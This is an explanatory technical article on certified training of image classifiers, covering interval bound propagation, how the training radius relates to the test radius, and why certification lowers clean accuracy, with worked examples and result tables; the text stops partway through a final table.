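# Choosing the perturbation radius in certified training while preserving clean accuracy

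## What do training radius, clean accuracy and certified accuracy mean?

Certified training methods produce neural-network classifiers with a proof that, for a given input, no change up to a stated size alters the predicted class. They grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies even though they look almost identical to ordinary ones. Most of the work concerns image classifiers on small benchmark sets, chiefly MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). Certified training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images, by an amount that depends heavily on the training radius, which is the size of the perturbations that the training loss takes into account.

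### Perturbations and their size

A guarantee needs a threat model, an exact statement of which changes an adversary may make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a set of allowed perturbations δ to each data point x. In interval-based training this set is almost always an ℓ∞ ball, meaning that every coordinate of x may change by at most ε, and all of them may change at once. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of δ, so a large change to one coordinate leaves less room for changes to the others.

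Papers usually give ε on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets each value shift by up to two steps (about 0.8% of the range) and ε = 8/255 by up to eight (about 3%). Neither shift is easy to see. Radii in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting all of them by 2/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.43, or 1.74 for a shift of 8/255. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets a single value change by 127 steps, more than any ℓ∞ radius commonly used on CIFAR-10 allows.

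### The training objective and its two substitutes

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss L small. Mądry and colleagues gave the adversary a move on every example first:

    min over θ of  E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the largest loss that an allowed perturbation of x can cause when y is the true label. E averages this loss over the data, and the outer minimum is over the model's parameters. When ε = 0, this is ordinary training.

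Finding the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and training needs a value for every example in every pass over the data. Each method therefore replaces the maximum with something easier to compute.

One substitute is an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts somewhere in the ball, takes a step that raises the loss, moves back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. Some allowed perturbation really does cause the loss that PGD reaches, so the true maximum is at least that high. The other substitute is a verifier, which reasons about the whole ball at once and returns a value that the loss cannot exceed. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the relation as a chain:

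    attack loss  ≤  worst-case loss  ≤  verified loss

Adversarial training minimises the left end and certified training minimises the right. Minimising the left end can still leave the middle large. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an "eight" that the network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search of the same ball found a perturbed image that the network classified as a "two".

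A network can withstand attacks on most images even when a verifier cannot prove its robustness on any of them. Melis and colleagues used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on which AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, failed for 72.41% of test images at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is reported as approximately zero because the verifier proved none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, and a timeout doesn't show that an adversarial example exists, so the network may well be stable on many of them. Using this network as a teacher, they trained a second one with a loss that includes interval bounds. The second network withstood attack on fewer images (68.39%), but the verifier proved 65.08%.

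### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest verifier in use, and the leading certified-training losses for ReLU networks rely on it. It encloses the allowed inputs in a box, then computes for each layer a box that must contain every neuron's value. Gowal and colleagues describe a box by its centre μ and half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and bias b maps the centre to Wμ + b and the half-width to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each end of an interval separately.

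Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B:

    h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)        score of A = h1
    h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)        score of B = h2 + 0.2

The input is x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.4, and its true class is A. Without perturbation, the scores are 1.0 and 0.4, so the margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest other score) is 0.6. The table shows the intervals as they pass through the network at two radii.

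| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| x1 + x2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| h1 = score of A | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| h2 | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| score of B | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| lowest A minus highest B | 0.2 | −0.2 |

At ε = 0.1, the lower bound on A's score exceeds the upper bound on B's, which proves that no perturbation within that radius can change the prediction from A to B. At ε = 0.2, the intervals overlap and the proof fails. The lower bound on the margin is 0.6 − 4ε, so IBP can't prove robustness once ε reaches 0.15.

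The network classifies every input in the box correctly at ε = 0.2. When x1 is at least x2, the margin is 2·x2 − 0.2, which is never below 0.2 in this box. When x1 is smaller than x2, the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.2, which is larger. No adversarial example exists until ε reaches 0.3. IBP fails to certify the network at 0.2 because it bounds the two scores independently. The lowest score of A requires x1 = 0.4 and the highest score of B requires x1 = 0.8, so no single input can produce both.

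With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), so we can calculate each loss in the chain for the same example. At ε = 0.2, a weak attack that only lowers x2 to 0.3 gives a loss of 0.51, the true worst-case loss is 0.60, and the IBP bound is 0.80.

IBP can give exact bounds. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) with inputs between −1 and 1. IBP bounds y between 0 and 2, which is the exact range because each input enters the calculation once. If the inputs are widened to ±1.5, the lower bound drops to −1, which the network reaches at x1 = x2 = 1.5. So an interval proof may fail because the network is fragile or because the bound is loose, and the bound alone is not enough to determine which.

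### Complete and incomplete verification

A verifier that can fail on a stable input, as IBP did at ε = 0.2, is incomplete. A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time. The argument above that split the box into x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2 was a small example of complete verification. Within each part, the uncertain ReLU becomes a linear function and the bound becomes exact. Each further uncertain ReLU can double the number of parts, so current tools use fast bounds to discard most parts and split only where those bounds are inconclusive. This method is called branch and bound. An annual competition compares such tools on standard hardware, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises its latest edition.

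In practice, even complete verifiers run under a time limit. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried a looser relaxation, and counted any image still undecided as a failure. The choice of verifier can change the reported certified accuracy considerably. For their CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, IBP alone verified 44.12% of the test images, and the slower procedure verified 50.02%. At 8/255, the figures were 31.56% and 32.04%. These results are from 2018 and come from networks trained with IBP. The IBP bound can be far worse on networks trained in other ways.

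### Two other certificates

A Lipschitz certificate uses a bound on how fast the network's output can change. If the margin changes by at most K per unit of input change, an input with margin m keeps its class for every perturbation smaller than m/K. If K instead bounds the change in the whole vector of scores in the ℓ2 norm, the radius is m/(√2·K). In the hand-worked network, the true ℓ∞ constant of the margin is 2, so the certified radius is 0.6/2 = 0.3, which is exact. For large networks, people usually use an upper bound on K, computed by multiplying the constants of the layers. In the hand-worked network that product is 4, which reduces the certified radius to 0.15. Lipschitz-margin training has its own parameter, the slack p, which sets how strongly the loss penalises a margin too small for the radius.

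Randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of x instead of the network's single answer. Suppose that under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ the network predicts the most likely class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee that the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates them by sampling, and the certificate holds only with high probability, as *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) explains.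 The noise level σ largely plays the role that the training radius plays in interval-based training.

### Two radii and three accuracies

The training radius (ε_train) is the ε used in the training loss. The test radius (ε_test) is the ε at which the verifier checks the trained model. The two don't have to be equal, as Gowal and colleagues noted when they introduced their version of IBP training. Many later papers report a single ε, usually the test radius. The training radius may be the same, or it may be a multiple of the test radius that is listed only among the hyperparameters.

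Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Mao and colleagues call it natural accuracy, and Melis and colleagues call it standard accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within the test radius changes the prediction. Adversarial accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under one particular attack. Older papers often report error rates, which are 100% minus these figures.

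Certified accuracy has to be stated with a test radius, unlike clean accuracy. For example, an MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained at ε_train = 0.4 had a clean accuracy of 98.34%. Its certified accuracy was 95.52% at a test radius of 0.2, 91.95% at 0.3 and 85.12% at 0.4.

Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because a proof that all points within ε_test of x receive the correct label also covers x itself. Adversarial accuracy lies between the two, because an image with a valid proof withstands every allowed attack, and an image that the model misclassifies without an attack already counts as an error. The student network of Melis and colleagues had 79.21% clean, 68.39% adversarial and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255. The last two figures differ by the 3.31% of images on which the attack failed but the verifier could not prove robustness.

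The ordering holds when the accuracies are measured for the same model on the same test set. A small gap between clean and certified accuracy does not by itself mean that a model is good. For example, a classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has 10% clean accuracy and 10% certified accuracy.

### Which baseline

Whether a certified model "preserves" clean accuracy depends on the model it is compared with. The literature uses either a network of the same architecture trained without a robustness objective, or a network that an earlier certified method produced for the same test radius.

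How good a certified method's clean accuracy looks on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on whether it is compared with ordinary training or with another certified method. Mao and colleagues measured 91.27% clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained seven-layer convolutional network. For MTL-IBP, a certified method whose loss mixes an attack term with an IBP term, they measured 78.82% at 2/255 and 54.28% at 8/255. Melis and colleagues' student reached 79.21% at 2/255, which is 0.39 percentage points above MTL-IBP but 12.06 below ordinary training. At 8/255, MTL-IBP is 37 points below the ordinarily trained network, so a new method could match it and still get nearly half of the unmodified images wrong.

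## Why does training for a certificate lower clean accuracy?

A 37-point drop in clean accuracy at 8/255 may occur because robustness requires a classifier to ignore features that are informative but easy to perturb, or because loose bounds in the training loss penalise networks that are in fact robust. Adversarial training helps to separate these causes. It is also used to make networks robust, but its loss contains no such bounds, so they can't explain the clean accuracy it loses.

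### Ordinary training as the reference

For most interval-based results on CIFAR-10, the closest baseline is the 91.27% clean accuracy that Mao and colleagues got by training a seven-layer network (CNN7) normally. With other networks, normal training reached 93.81% in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) and only 70.0% for a four-layer network in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021).

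Adversarial training at about 8/255 lowered the clean accuracy of Yang and colleagues' network from 93.81% to 83.51%, a loss of about ten points without any verifier in the training loop. MTL-IBP on CNN7 lost 37 points. The networks differ and the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training for robustness alone doesn't account for most of the loss at this radius.

### Useful features that an adversary can flip

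Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In a version with convenient numbers, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x1, equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. The other 100 features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and variance 1.

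The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An ordinary classifier will rely on that average.

An ℓ∞ adversary can move every weak feature by ε towards the wrong class. This lowers the mean of their average to 0.3 − ε, and the robust accuracy of classifying by that average to Φ(10(0.3 − ε)). The strong feature, x1, is always ±1, so no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its sign, and its accuracy stays at 90%. The two accuracies are equal near ε = 0.17. At larger radii, x1 has the higher robust accuracy, although it makes far more mistakes on unmodified inputs.

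A classifier can also use both kinds of feature by adding a fixed amount a to the average when x1 is positive and subtracting a when x1 is negative. The best a for a given radius ε is ln(9) / (200(0.3 − ε)), which grows without limit as ε approaches 0.3.

| ε | Average of weak features: robust accuracy | x1 alone: robust accuracy | Best combination: robust accuracy | Best combination: clean accuracy |
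|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 90.0% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 99.7% |
| 0.25 | 69.1% | 90.0% | 90.1% | 97.9% |
| 0.3 | 50.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Robustness requires giving up almost no clean accuracy up to ε = 0.2, but nearly ten points by ε = 0.3. At 0.3, the adversary can erase all the information about the label in the weak features, so the most robust classifier ignores them. The distribution determines where clean accuracy starts to fall and how abruptly. Real image data may not have such a sharp threshold.

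The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier. Let p be the accuracy of the strong feature and η the mean of the weak features. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) at ε ≥ 2η. For example, if p = 0.9 and η = 0.3, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 9% robust accuracy at ε = 0.6.

To exceed 90% accuracy, a classifier must follow the weak features whenever they contradict x1. At ε = 2η, an adversary can give the weak features of a negative example exactly the distribution they have for positive examples, so the classifier follows them and gets the example wrong. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

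Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern on MNIST with linear classifiers. Ordinary training on only the features that correlate well with the label produced a fairly robust model, and adding the weaker features raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. But they also found that with few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST, apparently because it worked as data augmentation. The benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

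### Are image classes close enough for this to matter?

Yang and colleagues dispute that the conflict carries over to image benchmarks. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, so boxes of radius 0.106 (about 27/255) around training images of different classes never overlap. The largest radius usually tested is 8/255. For test images, the smallest distance to a training image of another class was 0.220. They found similar results for the street-number dataset SVHN and a restricted version of ImageNet after removing a few duplicated or very noisy images.

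They then proved that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. The proof uses a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class. An example moved by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other class. The problem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet the condition, because normally distributed features are unbounded and examples with opposite labels can lie arbitrarily close together.

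I find the separation argument convincing for the benchmark images but much weaker for photographs in general. Fifty thousand points in 3,072 dimensions can be far apart even if the classes they came from overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. The nearest-class rule also requires the distance to every possible image of a class, but a training set contains only a sample of those images.

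Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm finds a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy, yet robust classification needs more data. Yang and colleagues' training runs fit this account. With adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 99.84% on the training images but only 83.51% on the test images. That gap of 16 points compares with 6 for ordinary training. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised test accuracy to 85.20%. The best clean accuracy among their robust models with dropout was 86.43%, still seven points below ordinary training.

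Some of the remaining loss may come from how adversarial training treats difficult images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the images whose predicted class could be changed by an attack of only 0.8/255. Training with weaker perturbations on those images left robustness almost unchanged, and a suitable choice of strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the other images destroyed robustness. The experiment involved no certificates, but it suggests that not all of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training is inherent to it.

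### Uncertain labels and the Bayes error

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a distribution. It is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class, as may be true of some images. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness raises it. Each example's label must hold for every point within ε, so points near a class boundary receive conflicting labels. On their account, certified training fits a blurred copy of the data distribution, and they prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error.

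Their clearest evidence comes from two synthetic problems with two-dimensional inputs, both at ε = 0.15. On "Moons", whose distribution they knew exactly, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 91.23% to 89.66%, and certified accuracy reached 84.24% against a calculated ceiling of 85.72%. On "Chan", the Bayes error rose from 5.39% to 9.66%, and blurring changed which class was more likely in the central region. The best classifier for the blurred data therefore misclassifies many of the original points there, which is how training for robustness would lower clean accuracy.

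For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, Zhang and Sun calculated a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy. I would treat this number with caution because the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs is unknown. They estimated it with kernel densities, which place a smooth bump on each sample and add the bumps together. The bumps can overlap even when the images are far apart. If the classes are in fact more than 2ε apart, blurring by ε leaves them disjoint and adds no error.

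Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, and that human annotators disagreed on the labels of over a third of CIFAR-10 images. But they estimate the Bayes error on unmodified images at no more than 5.2%, so ambiguity in those images explains only a small part of a 32.5% loss.

Later results don't settle the matter. The student network of Melis and colleagues has 65.08% certified accuracy, which is below the ceiling, but their adversarially trained teacher withstood AutoAttack on 72.41% of images at the same radius. Either the attack missed adversarial examples on about 5% of the images or the ceiling is too low. A ceiling on certified accuracy also doesn't limit clean accuracy, since a classifier may label many images correctly without being robust on them.

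The limit also depends on how strict the robustness requirement is. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers whose predictions need only hold with high probability over perturbations. Label uncertainty still limits the accuracy these classifiers can achieve, but only the uncertainty within a much smaller neighbourhood of each input matters.

### What loose bounds add

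In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) trained the same residual network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and with four certified methods, then ran AutoAttack on every model. The robustness figures are therefore adversarial accuracies, not certificates. A convex relaxation replaces the exact set of values a layer can produce with a larger set that is easier to handle, and IBP is the simplest example. The table compares adversarial training with FAST-IBP, a quicker form of IBP training. Clean accuracies are rounded.

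| Radius | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: under attack | FAST-IBP: clean | FAST-IBP: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83% | 62.2% | 64% | 52.4% |
| 4/255 | 81% | 49.4% | 55% | 41.5% |
| 8/255 | 76% | 30.2% | 46% | 32.5% |

At 8/255, the FAST-IBP and adversarially trained networks withstood the attack on similar shares of images, but FAST-IBP's clean accuracy was 30 points lower. That difference is hard to attribute to robustness itself. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training, because a stronger attack might break more of its predictions and a verifier might prove very few of them robust. The loss of clean accuracy is also not always large. On MNIST at 0.3, FAST-IBP withstood the attack more often than adversarial training (94.2% against 90.5%), and its clean accuracy was less than a point lower.

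These certified methods are older than mixed losses such as MTL-IBP. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reaches 78.82% clean accuracy, not far below the 83% of adversarial training here. At 8/255, MTL-IBP reaches 54.28% and adversarial training reaches 76%. The architectures differ, but mixed losses appear to have removed much of certified training's extra drop in clean accuracy at the small radius and far less of it at the large one.

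A synthetic problem gives clearer evidence, because the argument of Yang and colleagues shows that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for it. De Bartolomeis and colleagues placed two classes on concentric spheres in ten dimensions, 20 units apart, and allowed perturbations of length 5 along a chosen number of directions. Certified training with COAP, a tighter relaxation than IBP, still had up to 25 percentage points more clean error than adversarial training, and up to 45 percentage points more robust error. The gaps widened with more perturbation directions, larger perturbations, or a smaller distance between the spheres. The training set had 500 examples and the network had a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, so we can infer little about image classifiers from the sizes of these gaps.

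De Bartolomeis and colleagues link these results to unstable neurons. A ReLU neuron is unstable when its input can be either negative or positive within the perturbation ball, as h2 was in the hand-worked network at ε = 0.2. Relaxations are much looser for unstable neurons, and the number of these neurons rose under the same conditions that widened the accuracy gap. The evidence for this explanation is correlational because, as they point out, nobody can change that number while holding everything else fixed.

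### How interval bounds constrain the weights

IBP can be loose without any unstable neurons, even in a network with no ReLUs. Suppose two hidden neurons compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the output adds them. The output is 2·x1, so a perturbation of ε changes it by at most 2ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron a half-width of 2ε and the output a half-width of 4ε, because it doesn't account for the x2 terms canceling.

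For two linear layers with weights W1 and W2 and an input box of half-width r, the calculation is

    exact half-width  =  |W2·W1| r
    IBP half-width    =  |W2|·|W1| r

The interval from interval bound propagation (IBP) matches the exact output interval when all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. In a network with random normal weights, the signs are mixed, and the IBP interval is about √(2m/π) times too wide for a hidden layer of m neurons. With 100 neurons, it is about 8 times too wide.

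Training has to reduce the cancellation between paths or stop using the inputs that cause it. Shrinking all the weights isn't enough, because in a linear network without biases the margin shrinks in the same proportion as the interval, and a failed proof still fails. Reducing cancellation and dropping inputs both restrict the functions the network can fit, so clean accuracy can fall even when a robust network with cancelling paths would have done better. Researchers call this over-regularisation. Training with Lipschitz bounds multiplied layer by layer can have a similar effect by making a network smoother than the radius requires.

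In the example with 100 weak features, a loose bound acts like a larger radius. At ε = 0.1, the best robust classifier has 99.9% clean accuracy. If the training loss overstated the effect of every perturbation threefold, it would favour the classifier suited to ε = 0.3, which uses only x1 and has 90% clean accuracy. In a real network, the overstatement differs between images and changes during training, so no single factor converts the training radius into the effective one.

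### Why a tighter bound can train worse

If loose bounds cause the loss of accuracy, training with tighter bounds should recover it. Jovanović and colleagues tested this by training the same small convolutional networks with five different relaxations. They measured each relaxation's tightness on an MNIST network with standard training, using the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a higher number means a tighter bound. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training with each bound.

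| Bound used in training | Tightness | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The loosest bound gave the best result on both datasets, an outcome known as the paradox of certified training. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound would achieve at least as much certified accuracy as a looser one. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP and still did worse, so gradient descent must be failing to find the better weights.

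They identify two obstacles, discontinuity and sensitivity. CROWN's bound can be discontinuous because, for each unstable neuron, CROWN uses whichever of two lower bounds fits better, and a tiny change in a weight can switch the choice. In their three-layer example, the lower bound on an output is 1 until a weight w reaches zero, then drops at once to about 0, and the gradient before that point doesn't reflect the drop. Sensitivity is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first-layer weights move along a line, the IBP bound is piecewise linear, while the DeepZ bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree, for three linear layers of 100 neurons, could be as high as 60,000 in the worst case. Functions of this kind have many local optima where training can get stuck.

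Jovanović and colleagues also tested whether looseness does harm when the bound stays continuous. They widened every IBP interval by a fixed amount ω on each side before each ReLU. Certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 85.4% at ω = 0.01 to 80.0% at ω = 1 and 45.4% at ω = 3. IBP therefore seems to succeed despite its looseness, because it is easy to optimise. These results are certified accuracies, so they are only indirect evidence about clean accuracy.

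The paradox does not always hold. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that networks trained with COAP, which uses the same relaxation as DeepZ, withstood attack on 57.3% of images, compared with 52.4% for FAST-IBP, and had slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in clean accuracy was much larger for ℓ2 perturbations of length 36/255, where COAP had about 60%, ordinary IBP 38% and FAST-IBP 16%. Adversarial training kept about 85%, so even the tightest of these bounds lowered clean accuracy by about 25 points at a radius that is small by ℓ2 standards.

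## Should the training radius equal the radius being certified?

With unlimited data and an exact worst-case loss, the two radii should be equal, because training at ε_test searches directly for the classifier with the highest robust accuracy at ε_test. The example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones shows the effect of a mismatch. Each row below shows how the most robust classifier for one training radius performs at a test radius of 0.2.

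| ε_train | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 92.3% |
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 93.0% |
| 0.25 | 97.9% | 91.1% |
| 0.3 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Training at half the test radius loses 1.7 points of robust accuracy and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. Training at one and a half times the test radius loses 3.0 points of robust accuracy and 9.7 points of clean accuracy. Real training also has limited data and loose bounds, which shift the best training radius in opposite directions.

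### Reasons to go beyond the test radius, and the cost

Near a given radius, an image's certified margin is roughly m − sε, where m is the margin on the unmodified image and s is the rate at which the lower bound falls as the radius ε grows. Training can improve the certified margin by raising m or lowering s. At radius ε_train, lowering s by one unit improves it as much as raising m by ε_train. A larger training radius therefore puts more weight on lowering s and less on separating the classes, which is one way it can reduce clean accuracy.

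The usual argument for training at a larger radius is that margins shrink on new data. In the hand-worked network, m was 0.6 and s was 4, so IBP certified the image up to a radius of 0.15. Suppose the test radius is 0.14 and a similar image outside the training set has a margin of only 0.5. IBP certifies that image only up to 0.125, so the proof at 0.14 fails. If training had made the first image certifiable up to 0.165, the second would have been certifiable up to 0.14 with the same margin shortfall of 0.1. The extra radius needed is the margin shortfall divided by s, which is 0.025 here.

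Mao and colleagues found that networks from certified training with published hyperparameters often overfitted strongly in this way. A larger training radius is one way to leave a margin for unseen images, but they instead increased the penalty on large weights until training and validation performance roughly matched. For some methods, they also averaged the weights over the course of training.

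Training at ε_test with cross-entropy also continues to widen the certified margin after an example is certified, because the loss is still positive. With two classes, the loss is 0.69 when the margin is zero and 0.13 when it is 2.

Loose bounds are a reason to train at a smaller radius than the one being certified. The hand-worked network is robust up to 0.3, so if a complete verifier checks the finished model, training with interval bounds at 0.15 is enough for a certificate at almost twice that radius. Interval bounds already overstate the effect of a perturbation, and training beyond the test radius would overstate it further. If IBP is the final verifier, training and verification use the same bounds, so the case for a slightly larger training radius is stronger.

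Early work tended to train at a larger radius than the one being certified. Gowal and colleagues trained an MNIST network at 0.4 and tested it at 0.2 to 0.4, so the training radius was one to two times the test radius. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, describe the final training radius as usually equal to the test radius or slightly larger. Following earlier work, they mainly trained at 0.4 on MNIST, and their seven-layer network reached a mean clean accuracy of 97.67%. Mao and colleagues list the same figure for this method at a test radius of 0.3, so it probably comes from networks trained at 1.33 times the test radius.

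### Raising the radius from zero

ε_train is the final value of a schedule. Kaulen and colleagues describe the version now in general use. Training starts with a few warm-up epochs (passes through the training data) on the clean loss alone. During the ramp-up that follows, the radius rises from zero to ε_train, exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. In an 80-epoch ramp, the exponential part lasts 20 epochs and the linear part 60. Earlier schedules were linear throughout. The newer one keeps the radius smaller at the start, which makes training more stable. The remaining epochs use the full training radius, and Mao and colleagues reduce the learning rate only in this last phase. Shi and colleagues use "warmup" for the first two phases together.

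Without a ramp, training can diverge or settle on a useless network. Shi and colleagues trace this to two problems, and the first is that the bounds explode at the start of training. In a network with random weights, each layer after the first multiplies the expected width of the intervals by

    (n / 2) · E|w|

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|w| is the average absolute weight. The factor of one half is there because a ReLU removes half of the width on average. With Xavier initialisation, a standard way of choosing the starting weights, the multiplier is √n/4. That gives 6.0 for a layer with 576 inputs per neuron, 8.5 for 1,152 and 45 for 32,768.

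The seven-layer network CNN7 has two layers of the first size, two of the second and one of the third. Multiplying the growth factors of these five layers gives about 117,000. At 8/255, an input interval is 0.06 wide, so without batch normalisation it would grow to a width of several thousand before the final layer, leaving no useful margin. Starting from a radius near zero keeps the certified loss close to the clean loss and lets the weights adapt while the intervals are still narrow.

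The second problem is dead neurons, which are ReLUs whose input is negative throughout the box. They always output zero, so their output intervals have no width, and gradient descent on the IBP loss can tighten the bounds by switching neurons off. Gradients can't pass through dead neurons, and having too many reduces the network's capacity. Shi and colleagues found the imbalance between inactive and active neurons more severe when the ramp was shorter.

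To address both causes, they draw the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the multiplier exactly 1. They also add batch normalisation after every layer, which rescales the layer's values to a stable mean and variance. During the ramp, they penalise wide intervals and unbalanced neurons. The table shows clean and certified accuracy for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both versions have batch normalisation in every layer.

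| Schedule | Ordinary IBP: clean | Ordinary IBP: certified | With the other changes: clean | With the other changes: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-epoch ramp, 70 epochs in total | 41.3% | 30.1% | 43.4% | 31.2% |
| 80-epoch ramp, 160 epochs in total | 46.2% | 33.0% | 48.3% | 34.4% |

The longer schedule added about five points of clean accuracy, compared with two from the initialisation and the penalties. It also more than doubled the total training time, so the ramp may not explain the whole gain. On TinyImageNet, Shi and colleagues lengthened the ramp from 10 to 20 epochs while keeping the total at 80. Clean accuracy rose from 24.8% to 25.7%, and certified accuracy hardly changed.

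Later tuning favoured long ramps on CIFAR-10. For SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an attacked point instead of the whole ball, Kaulen and colleagues selected ramps of 104 to 108 epochs out of 160 at 2/255. In one of these settings, the network trained at the full radius for only the last 53 epochs. On TinyImageNet, shorter ramps of 25 to 44 epochs worked better for SABR. Kaulen and colleagues also allowed up to five warm-up epochs, while earlier work had used at most one. They attribute part of MTL-IBP's improvement at 2/255 to the four or five warm-up epochs selected there.

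### Ratios found by automatic search

Most papers set the ratio of training radius to test radius by hand. Kaulen and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy, tuning the ratio between 1.0 and 2.0 together with the loss weights, the learning rate and the schedule. The table gives the selected ratio for three points on each CIFAR-10 front, with clean and certified accuracy in brackets.

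| Test radius and method | Highest clean accuracy | Middle of the front | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 1.08 (81.54 / 62.82) | 1.17 (79.87 / 64.54) | 1.17 (79.10 / 64.61) |
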